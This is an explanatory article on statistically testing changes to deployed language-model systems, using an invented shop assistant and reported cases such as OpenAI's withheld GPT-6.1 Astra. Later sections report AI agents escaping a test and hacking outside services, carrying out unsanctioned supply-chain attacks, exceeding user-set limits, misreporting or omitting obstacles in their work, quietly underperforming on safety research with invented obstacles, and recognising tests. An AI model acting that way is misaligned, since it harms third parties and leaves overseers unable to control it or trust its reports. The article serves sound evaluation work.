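# Testing deployed language model systems for performance and safety, before and after changes

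## What a deployed system consists of and what can change in it

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or fragment of a word). People usually use one as part of a deployed system, such as a chatbot, a coding assistant or an automated help desk. The system consists of the model and everything around it that shapes what users get, including the instructions that precede each conversation and the filters that block some replies. Companies change these systems often, and they want to know whether a change improves performance, meaning how well the system does its job, and whether it makes the system less safe, meaning that it causes or contributes to harm more often or more severely. Knowing which model the system uses is not enough to answer either question.

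AIhub's *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (2024) described a trend towards systems that get their results by combining several components or several calls to a model. It gave the example of Google's Gemini model, which launched with a score on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models, that came from a procedure calling the model 32 times. The score depended partly on that procedure, which made the comparison with a single call to GPT-4 questionable.

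### One system, part by part

In an invented example, an online shop runs an assistant that answers customers' questions. One customer writes that the cord of a kettle she bought 40 days ago is scorched, and asks what to do. The shop accepts ordinary returns for 30 days but refunds faulty goods for a year.

The model runs on the servers of a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The shop's software sends text to it through an API, which lets one program call another, and selects the model by an identifier. The system prompt, a block of standing instructions, comes before the customer's message. *τ²-Bench* (2025), a set of simulated customer service tasks for testing such assistants, includes a typical system prompt. This prompt instructs the assistant to follow the policy, allows either a message or a tool call in each turn but never both, and then gives the policy.

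A retrieval step searches the shop's help pages for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. In the kettle case, it should find the rule on faulty goods. If it finds only the 30-day rule, even an excellent model will probably turn the customer away. Tools let the model take actions, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund. The model writes a command in a fixed form, the shop's software runs it, and the software returns the result to the model without showing it to the customer.

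Sampling settings govern how the software picks each token. The model computes a score *z* for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random with probability

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where T is the temperature. With two possible tokens whose scores differ by 1, the favourite comes up 73% of the time at T = 1 and 88% of the time at T = 0.5. The same customer asking the same question twice can therefore get two different answers. A low temperature does not remove all of the variation, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, explain: the scores themselves fluctuate between identical requests, because other requests in the same batch affect the computation and because successive requests may land on different hardware.

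Reasoning effort is another setting, which controls how much intermediate working the model produces before it answers. More effort usually improves quality but makes answers slower and more expensive. Filters are separate classifiers that screen the customer's message or the draft reply, and one might block a sound warning about electric shock. The interface determines what the customer can do with an answer, such as reach a human agent or open a claim form.

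Users are part of the system too, since their phrasing, patience and needs shape the conversation. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) gave an assistant a written policy and tools, and varied how the simulated customer talked, what they asked for and how they responded to a refusal. In a pilot run with one model, customer behaviour changed the result only where the policy left room for a different outcome. The benchmark kept only those cases, 132 in all, so its scores describe situations that customers can influence, not customer service in general.

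### Kinds of change

The most obvious change is replacing the model, which can alter the form a fault takes as well as its severity. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had models from five providers play a venture investor who reads a start-up pitch and decides whether to invest and how much. The founders differed only in name and university, and every model favoured founders from elite universities. DeepSeek's model of September 2025 did so mainly through the amount it invested, while its successor a year later did so mainly through the decision to invest at all. Between the two models, the gap in funding rates grew from 7 to 33 percentage points, and the gap in amounts among funded founders shrank from €30,435 to €9,403. A test that compared only those amounts would have shown the bias shrinking and missed its growth in funding decisions.

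A provider can also replace a model without changing its name. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists several updates in 2026 to the model behind the identifier `chat-latest`, and the company recommends other models for production use.

Further training, or fine-tuning, adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its scores) on new examples, such as the shop's past chats. Chauvin and colleagues point out that fine-tuning typically changes all the weights, so training in one domain can alter responses in another. A shop that trains for a friendlier tone could shift how the assistant handles refunds or dangerous appliances.

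Editing a prompt changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) ran one model, GPT-OSS-20B, on the same tasks with the same sampling settings and random seed, varying the prompt wording and the reasoning depth. Prompts that sounded like an exam lengthened the model's reasoning by hundreds to more than a thousand characters and made it less likely to give only the answer when asked to, with limited or inconsistent gains in accuracy. Prompts that praised caution somewhat reduced confident errors at high reasoning depth, while prompts that praised competence produced shorter but riskier answers. The study tested only one fairly small model, so the size of these effects may not carry over to others, but its design leaves little besides the wording to explain the differences. The same model can also have different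 prompts in different products. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company periodically updates the instructions behind its Claude apps, and those updates do not apply to businesses that call Claude through the API.

A change to a default setting is easier to miss, because a team that leaves the setting blank gets whatever value the provider chooses. OpenAI made medium the default reasoning effort for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes user complaints partly to a lower default reasoning effort in Claude Code, although the underlying API had not changed.

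A data update, such as a new help page, may make a system less safe even if the text seems harmless. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025), Meta's Llama-3-8B gave unsafe responses 0.3% of the time without retrieval and 7.9% of the time when it received documents rated as safe. Some of those documents may still have been harmful, because the rating came from Llama Guard, an automatic classifier trained mainly on responses rather than documents. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) addresses this doubt by changing one variable at a time, comparing no retrieval, random documents, documents on the topic, and documents with the exact answer. It tests separately whether unsafe responses come from harmful content or just from longer input.

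Providers also make changes without telling anyone. Every hour for more than four months, Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 model endpoints at ten providers and recorded the probabilities of the reply's first token. They flagged 37 sudden shifts at seven providers, but none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, and no provider confirmed a specific change. Lambda and Nebius declined to share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Over a longer span, Facchini found that a dated OpenAI model, tested under the same identifier with identical prompts, showed a different overall pattern of bias in September 2026 than in September 2025. A difference this large would occur by chance about once in 200 tries (p = 0.005), although none of the nine measured biases had clearly moved individually under the stricter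 analysis. A provider's own testing gives the shop limited protection against such changes because, as *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) argues, the provider cannot anticipate what each application requires.

Finally, a system's surroundings can change while the system stays the same. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) distinguishes data drift, in which the inputs change, from concept drift, in which the right answer to a given input changes. Data drift occurs after Christmas, when the shop hears from many more people who want to return gifts they did not buy. Concept drift occurs if the law extends the period for faulty goods, which makes the old answer about the kettle wrong.

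### Output, behaviour and outcome

After the assistant replies to the kettle's owner, testers can measure three things. The output is the reply, which a grader (a person, a program or another language model) can score for accuracy or tone. Her behaviour is what she does next, such as thanking the assistant, clicking a link, closing the chat or asking for a human. The outcome is what happens to her because she used the system, in this case whether she gets her refund and stops using a dangerous kettle.

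Suppose the assistant tells the customer, politely and in good English, that the return period ended ten days ago. She thanks it and never writes again. The shop's dashboard records the case as solved, but she has lost a refund she was owed and may still be using the kettle. Or suppose the reply is correct and complete but six paragraphs long, and she stops reading on her phone before she reaches the link to the claim form. A grader would give that reply full marks. A clumsy two-line message that tells her to unplug the kettle and confirms the refund would serve her better than either reply.

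Test designers try to judge more than the wording of an assistant's replies. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) describes τ-Bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, as judging an assistant by whether the shop's or airline's database ends in the one correct state and whether the replies contain the necessary information. *CXBench* (2026) has a simulated customer confirm that the details in a form match the customer's private facts. A customer could confirm these details even if the assistant broke the rules, so *CXBench* separately checks whether the assistant made the required disclosures and kept within the limits on promises.

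User behaviour can easily mislead as evidence, though it is convenient because companies already log it. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* gives the example of a tool that warns programmers about passwords and keys left in their code. A programmer who dismisses a warning may have found it mistaken, but may also have replaced the key, accepted the risk or wanted to clear the warning to get on with other work. GitHub's engineers therefore treated dismissals only as signals, and they recommend manual review where it matters whether a warning was correct.

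### What it means for a change to have an effect

The current version is the system now in use, and the candidate version is the changed system that may replace it. Each version is a complete configuration, so GitHub recorded the prompt, model, dataset version and system settings for every test run and changed one major thing at a time. A team that changes the prompt and the model together cannot tell which change helped.

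Let Y_i(1) be the outcome for customer i if the candidate version answers her, and Y_i(0) the outcome if the current version does. The causal effect of the change on her is the difference

Y_i(1) − Y_i(0).

But she writes in only once, and only one version answers, so one of the two results needed for the subtraction is missing. Asking her to try again with the other version would not supply it, because she would already have read an answer.

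Comparing customers who used one version with customers who used the other can show an effect that doesn't exist if the two groups differ. Suppose both versions solve 80% of simple cases and 40% of hard ones, so the change makes no difference. The shop lets customers choose the candidate version, and three quarters of those who do have simple cases, compared with half of the rest. The candidate version then solves 70% of its cases and the current version 60%. Comparing December with January has the same weakness, because the customers differ as well as the system.

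Random assignment removes it. If a coin toss picks the version each customer gets, the choice is unrelated to how hard the case is, how patient the customer is, or any unrecorded trait. The average of Y(1) among customers who get the candidate version then differs only by chance from its average among all customers, and the same holds for Y(0) in the other group. The difference between the two groups' averages is therefore an unbiased estimate of the average effect. It doesn't measure the effect on any one person, and an average near zero can result from large effects in opposite directions. *Safe Evaluation and Rollout of AI Models* (Burns, 2025) treats this mixture as normal for language models. A new model or prompt may improve some responses and worsen others, so a release rarely gives a clean signal of "working" or "broken". The average can improve even when the candidate version has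 a regression, meaning that it does worse at something the current version did acceptably.

Software can send the same stored question to both versions of a system and keep both replies, as Ahmed and colleagues did with their two wordings. This compares outputs but not customers' reactions, because no customer receives the replies. It also works only while the old version is still available. Facchini could run OpenAI's old and new models on the same day, but the earlier Google, DeepSeek and Mistral models were no longer available through the access routes he had used. Those comparisons, including the DeepSeek one above, therefore do not separate the effect of changing the model from the effects of anything else that changed over the year.

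### Confidence intervals and power

Even when customers are assigned to versions at random, chance affects the measured difference. Suppose 1,000 customers get each version, and the candidate solves 620 cases while the current version solves 600. The estimated gain is 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2.3 to +6.3 points. Intervals computed this way cover the true value in 95% of repetitions of the experiment. Because this one includes negative values, the shop cannot rule out that the change made the system slightly worse. With 10,000 customers per version and the same rates, the interval narrows to about 0.6 to 3.4 points, which is entirely above zero.

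Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size when the effect exists. If the candidate version raises the rate from 60% to 62%, a test with 1,000 customers per group has only about a 15% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level. Reaching the customary 80% power takes roughly 9,300 customers per group. Finding no harm in a small test is therefore weak evidence that there is none. To show that a candidate version is not appreciably worse, a company needs a confidence interval that excludes any loss beyond the non-inferiority margin, which is the largest worsening it agreed in advance to accept.

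These calculations count independent cases, which may be far fewer than the rows of data. Facchini made 5,400 calls in each run but used only 36 founder names. In the OpenAI model that kept its identifier, the advantage of an elite university fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations over the year. The 95% interval for the fall is 0.03 to 0.17 if every call is treated as independent, but the fall is not distinguishable from chance if the names are the unit of analysis.

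### Kinds of evidence

Methods for testing a change differ in who they put at risk during the test. Those that expose nobody to the new replies cannot measure how the replies affect people.

| Kind of evidence | Who is exposed | What it measures | When it is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline comparison on stored test cases | Nobody | Outputs | Before release |
| Deployment simulation: new replies to past real conversations | Nobody; users never see the new replies | Outputs | Before release |
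| Controlled trial of people working with the system | Participants in the trial | Outputs, behaviour and outcomes | Before or after release |
| A/B test: chance assigns live users to one of two versions | Some of the live users | Mainly behaviour, sometimes outcomes | During release |
| Observation after release | Everyone who uses the system | Behaviour, complaints, incidents and some outcomes | After release |

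## Why safety and performance are both tested before release, and how to combine the results

Testing before release costs money and delays whatever good a change would do. The argument for testing both performance and safety at that stage has four premises. A gain in performance does not reliably bring a gain in safety. A rollback, or return to the previous version, prevents further harm but cannot undo all the harm already caused. Harms are much rarer than successes, so a test large enough to measure performance is usually too small to measure safety. The fourth premise, which people often leave unstated, is that tests before release catch enough problems to justify the expense and delay.

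### How well the premises hold

A company needs to measure both performance and safety because a change can improve one and worsen the other. Some changes improve both. When the online shop's assistant finds the rule on faulty goods more often, it solves more cases and wrongly turns away fewer customers. But if the shop makes the assistant grant refunds more readily, it may solve more cases while also paying people who have no right to a refund.

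A single release can make one version of a model safer and another less safe. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, its published account of how it tested the model, reports results on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model break its rules. The "thinking" version, which reasons before it answers, did better than its GPT-5.1 counterpart, while the "instant" version did worse than its own. Some of the instant version's recorded errors were grading mistakes, but the rest appeared to be a regression on some requests involving illicit activity. The instant version still did better than an October release of GPT-5, so whether it looked safer depended on which model OpenAI compared it with.

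More capable models can also do harm in new ways. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran several OpenAI models in simulated cybersecurity scenarios. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which AISI ran on a smaller set of tests. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people install. OpenAI's standard safeguards were off, so these figures describe the models and not the deployed systems. OpenAI presented Astra as an advance in both the speed and the safety of computer use. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned at the launch that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment" (Bensinger,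 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*). Alignment here means that a model's behaviour reflects human values.

Whether a rollback is enough depends on the harm. The shop can trace and pay customers it wrongly turned away, but it can do much less for a customer whose kettle has caught fire. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* lists several harms that would be hard to reverse. OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little human help, broke into Australia's Medicare system and a German coding forum. OpenAI also found more than 50 instances in which agents had posted ChatGPT users' images to photo-sharing websites, and going back to an older model would not retrieve any copies that strangers had made.

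Some of these harms began in tests, which complicates the case for testing before release. Bensinger recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a secure test and hacked into Hugging Face, an open-source platform. Such testing protects outsiders only if the agent can't act outside the test environment, for example because its real tools have been replaced with simulated ones.

A test large enough to measure performance can miss rare harms. Suppose the shop's assistant gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 conversations. A test of 3,550 conversations is enough to detect a gain of three percentage points in the share of cases solved, but it has a 70% chance of containing no dangerous advice. If the shop handles 10,000 conversations a day, its customers will receive dangerous advice about once a day.

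Testers can see harm more often by choosing situations that invite it. If two models' rates were as far apart as the 6.3% and 29.2% in AISI's simulations, about 40 runs per model would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But testers can't tell how often harm occurs in ordinary use from its rate in deliberately difficult situations.

It is harder to establish whether tests catch enough problems to justify the time and money they take. OpenAI's tests found the regression in GPT-5.2 and, later, problems serious enough to stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Those cases show that tests can find regressions, but not what share they find, because the ones they miss stay hidden until users run into them. The harm a missed regression can do also depends on what changed. A shop that rewords its assistant's greeting needs less testing than one that lets the assistant issue refunds without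 approval.

### Objections to testing both, or to testing first

Some people regard safety as part of performance. A reply that endangers a customer is a bad reply, so the company could subtract the cost of harm from the value of solved cases and release whichever version has the higher total. Suppose each solved case counts as 1 and each harmful reply as −w. If the candidate version raises the success rate by 3 points and the harm rate by 0.3 points, the average score changes by

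0.03 − 0.003w,

which is positive whenever w is below 10. The decision depends entirely on whether one harmful reply is worse than ten unsolved cases, and a team that is eager to launch can choose a convenient w.

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, accept this kind of weighting for harms with a defensible price, such as a refund issued in error. They reject it for harms such as a severe clinical error or the disclosure of sensitive personal data, which people can rank by severity but cannot convert into money. They propose a score called risk-adjusted deployment efficiency, which is the value of completed requests minus running costs and priced harms. They also set a separate upper limit on the probability of each severe harm, and a system that exceeds any limit is excluded whatever its score.

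Even when no severe harms are involved, a score can mislead because of how it combines value and cost. Abbas and colleagues compare a system that completes 20% of requests at $0.01 per request with one that completes 90% at $0.10, where each completion is worth $1. Dividing value by cost gives the first system 20 and the second 9. Subtracting cost from value gives $0.19 and $0.80 per request, which favors the second system, as almost any operator would. Their case rests on reasoning rather than experiments, but the arithmetic is enough to show that a ratio can favor the wrong system.

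Combining results into a single overall score is also difficult in practice. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how the music service Spotify decides whether to release changes. It notes that designing such a score usually takes lengthy research and strong agreement within a company, and that a complicated score makes results hard to understand.

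Still, the objection partly applies to fixed limits. If the limit on extra harm is 0.3 points, a version that raises harm by 0.29 points passes without penalty, while one that raises it by 0.31 is rejected however much it improves performance. A company can reduce this problem by first excluding versions that exceed its limits and then weighing harms and benefits among the rest.

GitHub did something similar with its tool for finding passwords and keys in code. Its engineers wanted fewer false alarms, but they treated recall, the share of real secrets the tool flags, as a safety constraint. A version could advance only if any fall in recall stayed within a range they set beforehand. Among the versions that met this condition and were practical to run, they chose the one that removed the most false alarms.

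Some critics accept that safety needs its own measure but object to testing before release. They would give the candidate version to 1% of users, watch closely and roll back at the first sign of trouble. Real users do things that no tester thought of, and a rollback can be quick. OpenAI, for example, withdrew its April 2025 update to GPT-4o within days.

However, a release to few users is a poor way to find rare harms because it gathers few cases. If the shop has 10,000 conversations a day, a release to 1% of customers gives the candidate version about 100 of them. Ruling out a 0.3-point rise in a 1% harm rate would take about 8,700 conversations with the candidate, or nearly three months, even with the other 99% of customers as a comparison group. A rollback also depends on somebody noticing the harm, which may not happen when a customer thanks the assistant and never writes again, as the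 kettle's owner did.

A small release is more useful as a stage after testing. In addition to running its own safety tests on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI planned to first let a group of testers use the model for advanced cybersecurity work, and then widen access for defensive use.

The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can measure the outcomes of real use before it begins. An offline test can check that a reply contains the link to a claim form, but not whether the customer will find it on her phone. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and AISI acknowledged that this could have affected Astra's behaviour in its simulations.

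But some failures can be found before any customer uses the assistant. If it recommends using a kettle with a scorched cord in a test, the shop has enough reason to stop the release. Good test replies are weaker evidence for going ahead. Similarly, when GitHub's offline tests showed 95% fewer false alarms with recall inside the permitted range, the company took this as grounds for an online experiment, not as proof of how the system would behave in every real situation.

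### The release rule

Let S be the candidate version's success rate minus the current version's, and let H be the same difference in harm rates. With m as the non-inferiority margin for the harm rate, the company releases the candidate only if the evidence shows that

S > 0 and H < m.

A superiority test checks the condition on performance. Its null hypothesis, the claim that the data must refute, is that the candidate is no better (S ≤ 0). The candidate passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for S lies above zero.

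A non-inferiority test checks the safety condition. The company starts by assuming that the candidate is worse by at least the margin (the null hypothesis, H ≥ m), and passes it only if the whole interval for H lies below m.

An ordinary test for a difference starts from the opposite presumption, that the two versions are equally harmful, so a finding of "no significant difference" does not show that the candidate is safe. Suppose the candidate raises the shop's rate of harmful replies from 1% to 1.3%. A test with 3,550 cases per version would miss this rise 78% of the time. A smaller test would miss it more often, so a company that treated "no significant difference" as proof of safety would make its products look safer by testing them less.

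The two kinds of test can disagree in either direction. The table shows the outcome of each for four possible results when the margin is 0.3 percentage points.

| 95% interval for the change in harm rate, in points | Ordinary test for a difference | Non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 to +0.2 | No significant difference | Passed |
| −0.5 to +0.5 | No significant difference | Not passed |
| +0.05 to +0.25 | Significantly worse | Passed |
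| +0.4 to +0.9 | Significantly worse | Not passed |

A candidate with an interval from +0.05 to +0.25 passes even though the data show that it does more harm, which can make people uneasy. Schultzberg and colleagues describe Spotify's full rule, which blocks such a release. Spotify ships a change only if at least one success metric is significantly better, every guardrail metric (a measure that a change must not worsen beyond a set limit) is significantly non-inferior, no metric is significantly worse, and the experiment passes checks on its validity.

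Spotify also has deterioration metrics, which can block a release only when they get significantly worse. In one of the paper's examples, a feature is meant to increase the minutes of music people play. Podcast minutes are a guardrail, so that music does not grow at their expense, but the share of users whose app crashes is only a deterioration metric. A feature that caused more crashes would therefore pass on that measure if the experiment was too small to detect them. This may be acceptable for a music app, but a company that treated its rate of dangerous replies as a deterioration metric would again be relying on the absence of a significant difference.

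### How many cases the tests need

A standard formula gives the number of cases needed for each version, or arm, of a test:

n per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / d².

The constant 1.96 comes from the 95% confidence interval and 0.84 from a power of 80%. If the constants are not rounded, the square of their sum is 7.85. Here p1 and p2 are the expected rates under the two versions, and d is the distance the test must be able to distinguish. The expression in square brackets measures how much the results vary by chance.

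To detect a rise in the shop's success rate from 70% to 73%, the calculation is

7.85 × (0.210 + 0.197) / 0.03² ≈ 3,550 cases per version.

For safety, suppose that both versions really produce harmful replies in 1% of cases and that the shop wants to exclude a rise of 0.3 points. The distance d is now the margin, and the calculation becomes

7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0099) / 0.003² ≈ 17,300 cases per version.

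In this example, the safety test needs almost five times as many cases as the performance test. Harm rates have about 20 times less variance than success rates, which reduces the number of cases needed. But the distance is ten times smaller, and because it is squared in the calculation, this multiplies the number of cases by 100. If the shop ran only the 3,550 cases that the performance test needs, two equally safe versions would have just a 25% chance of passing the safety test.

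The number of cases needed also depends heavily on the assumption that the versions are equally safe. If the candidate's true harm rate is 1.1%, it is within the margin but only 0.2 points below the limit, so the shop needs about 40,800 cases per version to have an 80% chance of passing it. If the true rate is 0.9%, about 9,200 per version are enough.

A company can test fewer cases if it accepts weaker evidence. With the value 1.96, a candidate that is worse by exactly the margin has a 2.5% chance of passing. Accepting a 5% chance changes the value to 1.645 and lowers the safety requirement from 17,300 to about 13,600 cases. All these figures assume that the cases are independent and that each version is tested on its own set.

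### When a test finds no failures

For the most serious harms, a test will often find no failures at all. If the probability of failure is p in each case, then n independent cases contain no failures with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the limit is about 3/n, known as the rule of three. With no failures in 300 cases, the true rate could be as high as 1%, and with none in 3,000 it could be as high as 0.1%. At 10,000 conversations a day, a rate of 0.1% means ten failures daily. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, the shop would need 30,000 cases without a failure. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

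These limits hold only if the test cases resemble real use and the grader recognises every failure. If the grader misses half of the failures, the limit for a test with no detected failures doubles to about 6/n. A larger test does not help with situations that the test set leaves out. For example, 30,000 questions provide very little evidence about the kettle case if none of them concerns an electrical appliance.

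The rule of three also bounds each version's failure rate separately, so it doesn't measure the difference between them. If neither version fails in 3,000 cases, both rates are probably below 0.1%, but the candidate's rate could still be several times the current version's.

### Passing several tests at once

Statisticians usually demand stronger evidence from each test when they run several, because every extra test is another chance of a false positive. The release rule needs no such correction, since the candidate must pass both tests. If the candidate is truly too harmful, it can be approved only by passing the safety test by chance, which happens at most 2.5% of the time. Adding a performance test cannot increase that probability, because the candidate must pass that test too.

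The risk of a false positive is higher when success on any one of several metrics is enough. With five independent success metrics, each with a 2.5% chance of a false positive, a useless change has a 12% chance of appearing to improve at least one. Schultzberg and colleagues therefore divide the permitted false positive rate by the number of success metrics, but leave it unchanged for each guardrail.

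Requiring every test to pass reduces power. If a good candidate has an 80% chance of passing each of two independent tests, it passes both only 64% of the time. With ten such tests, the chance falls below 11%, so the company would reject almost nine out of ten good candidates. Schultzberg and colleagues found no earlier discussion of this problem in the literature on online experiments, although statisticians knew of it in other fields.

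Their remedy is to give each test more power. If the whole decision may wrongly reject a good candidate with probability β, and there are G guardrails, each test may do so with probability

β / (G + 1),

where the extra 1 stands for the test of success. With one guardrail and β = 20%, each test needs 90% power. With four guardrails it needs 96%, which raises the shop's requirement from 17,300 to about 30,300 cases per version if every guardrail is as demanding as the harm rate. This method works whatever the relationship between the metrics, so it asks for more cases than necessary when they tend to pass or fail together.

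The 64% figure applies when each test has exactly 80% power. If the shop measures both success and harm on the same 17,300 cases per version, the performance test will almost certainly detect a real gain of three points in success. The chance of passing both tests is then about 80%, and nearly all of the risk of rejection comes from the safety test.

### Choosing the margin

A statistical test can show whether the candidate stays within a margin, but not what the margin should be. One way to judge a proposed margin is to work out how many people it could affect. For the shop, which has 10,000 conversations a day, a margin of 0.3 percentage points allows up to 30 more harmful replies a day. That might be tolerable if the harm is a delayed refund, but not if it is advice that could start a fire. The shop should therefore set a separate margin for each harm instead of combining them in one rate.

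A tighter margin is expensive because it requires more cases. Reducing it from 0.3 to 0.1 points multiplies the number by nine, to about 155,000 per version, which gives a company a financial reason to prefer a loose margin. With a margin of zero, no test would have reasonable power to approve an equally safe candidate. The company also needs to set the margin before seeing the results, since anyone who chooses it afterwards can make them pass. For the same reason, a trial of an AI system in Kenya provides weaker evidence about safety because it had no non-inferiority plan. GitHub set its permitted fall in recall beforehand, but its account does not give the figure, so outsiders cannot judge whether it was strict.

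The team that built the candidate is poorly placed to choose alone, because it wants to release its work. Schultzberg and colleagues describe one way to divide the authority. A company can use its experimentation platform to require every team to show that a change does not damage certain important metrics, while each team chooses how to measure success. At the shop, the people responsible for product safety could set the margin for dangerous advice, and the team that runs the assistant could decide which improvements to pursue.

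The right limit also depends on where people use the system. Abbas and colleagues treat the tolerated probability of each severe failure as a property of the setting, not of the model. A research assistant can have a moderate limit because its users can often check the answer, but Abbas and colleagues recommend an extremely low one for severe errors in a clinical assistant. A provider that sells the same model for both uses cannot choose one limit that suits everyone. The people harmed by failures often have no say in the limit, which is a reason for regulators or independent reviewers to help set it when the stakes are high.

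Harm can build up over repeated releases if each version is compared only with the one before it. If five successive versions each raise the harm rate by 0.3 percentage points, and the rule allows an increase of that size, the rate rises from 1% to 2.5%. A company can prevent this by also comparing each candidate with a fixed older version, or by setting an absolute ceiling on the harm rate.

### Over-refusal

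A system can reduce its harm rate by doing less. If the shop's assistant answered every message by telling the customer to phone the help desk, a grader looking for dangerous advice would find none. But the assistant would be over-refusing, which means declining legitimate requests that it could have handled safely.

Suppose the current version answers 10,000 questions and gives 100 harmful replies. A candidate version refuses 3,000 of them at random and gives 70 harmful replies to the remaining 7,000. Harmful replies have fallen from 1% to 0.7% of questions, but they are still 1% of answers. The candidate is less useful and no better at avoiding harm when it answers. A refusal can itself be harmful, for example if the assistant declines to discuss electrical safety with the owner of an unsafe kettle and she carries on using it.

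The performance half of the release rule gives some protection against over-refusal if the company counts every refusal of a legitimate request as a failure. If refusals are left out, a system can improve its success rate by answering only easy questions. Even when refusals are counted, the average can hide over-refusal on an uncommon topic, so the company should also track results on a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as questions about how to dispose of a damaged battery.

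Refusals are harder to count when they are hidden. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI investigated complaints that GPT-6 Astra was quietly underperforming on AI safety research. The model sometimes stopped work or cited invented obstacles instead of openly refusing. It completed 10% of the items on a hidden checklist in safety research tasks, compared with 16% in tasks on measuring basic capabilities. Differences in task difficulty could explain part of that gap. But OpenAI also found a grader that scored hidden refusals above open ones, and its engineers thought that safety training might have accidentally rewarded evasion. They found no evidence that the model was deliberately sabotaging research.

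Safeguards outside the model can also make a system less useful. Bensinger reports that OpenAI warned that the additional security checks around Astra could sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. A company that tests the model without those checks will overestimate how useful the deployed system is, and may underestimate how safe it is.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

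In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October inside ChatGPT and its coding product Codex. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, describes the model as better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits that users set. It could continue without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools or services even when doing so could be unsafe. It was also less reliable in explaining what it had done.

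Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and communication with users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). She also said that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off. Here the trade-off was with "model laziness", OpenAI's term for a model stopping before it has finished a task. Digital Trends reports that Astra had become better at avoiding this. A model that gives up less easily can be more useful, but it can also push past obstacles that are there for a reason. A test that measured only completed tasks would have counted both kinds of persistence as success.

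The decision matches the release rule, since a gain in performance did not make up for a loss in safety. In the quoted remarks, Jain put no number on OpenAI's bar, so it is unclear how the company defines it. OpenAI also ran the tests and judged the results itself. Engadget reports that the company planned to find the cause of the problems, keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 and use further training to reward the correct behaviour.

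Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months after holding back GPT-6.1. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. The safety results were mixed. The blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes the system card as stating that the new models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes its similar alignment scores less reassuring.

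"Similarly" could mean that OpenAI had ruled out any worsening beyond a set margin, or only that it had found no significant difference. The worsening on omitted obstacles matters more, because OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 partly for reporting its own work poorly. OpenAI may have judged this worsening small enough to accept, or decided that the other improvements outweighed it. The release rule would not allow the second reason if the worsening exceeded the margin.

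The system card, as thezvi quotes it, also states that OpenAI adjusted when both GPT-6.2 models refuse high-risk requests after it saw that they had become less resistant to jailbreaks. Such an adjustment creates a new candidate version. Stricter refusals may block more legitimate requests as well as more jailbreaks, so earlier performance results no longer describe the system that users receive.

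## Running the old and new versions on the same test cases

After an adjustment like OpenAI's to its GPT-6.2 models, a company can find out what else has changed by giving the old and new versions the same stored cases and comparing the replies one by one. Engineers call this offline evaluation because no user receives the answers. It is quick enough to repeat for every change, even a new word in a prompt. Shared standards for it are still new. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on a first public draft of its guidance in a notice titled *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

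### Building a test set and keeping it useful

The online shop should take most of its test cases at random from real customer messages, with personal details removed, because only a random sample shows how often each version succeeds in ordinary use. It should add failures that customers or staff have already found, such as when the assistant treated a scorched cord as an ordinary return. It also needs stress tests, in which staff try to provoke rare or serious errors, for example by posing as a customer who insists that a manager has already approved her refund.

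*A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale* (Kulkarni, Bhatawdekar and Garcia, 2025) describes how Dropbox built its test sets for Dash, an assistant that searches people's work files. The team began with public question sets, added logs from employees trying the product, and had language models write more questions about tables, images and tutorials. The core set also includes questions that have no answer, which can show whether the assistant makes one up.

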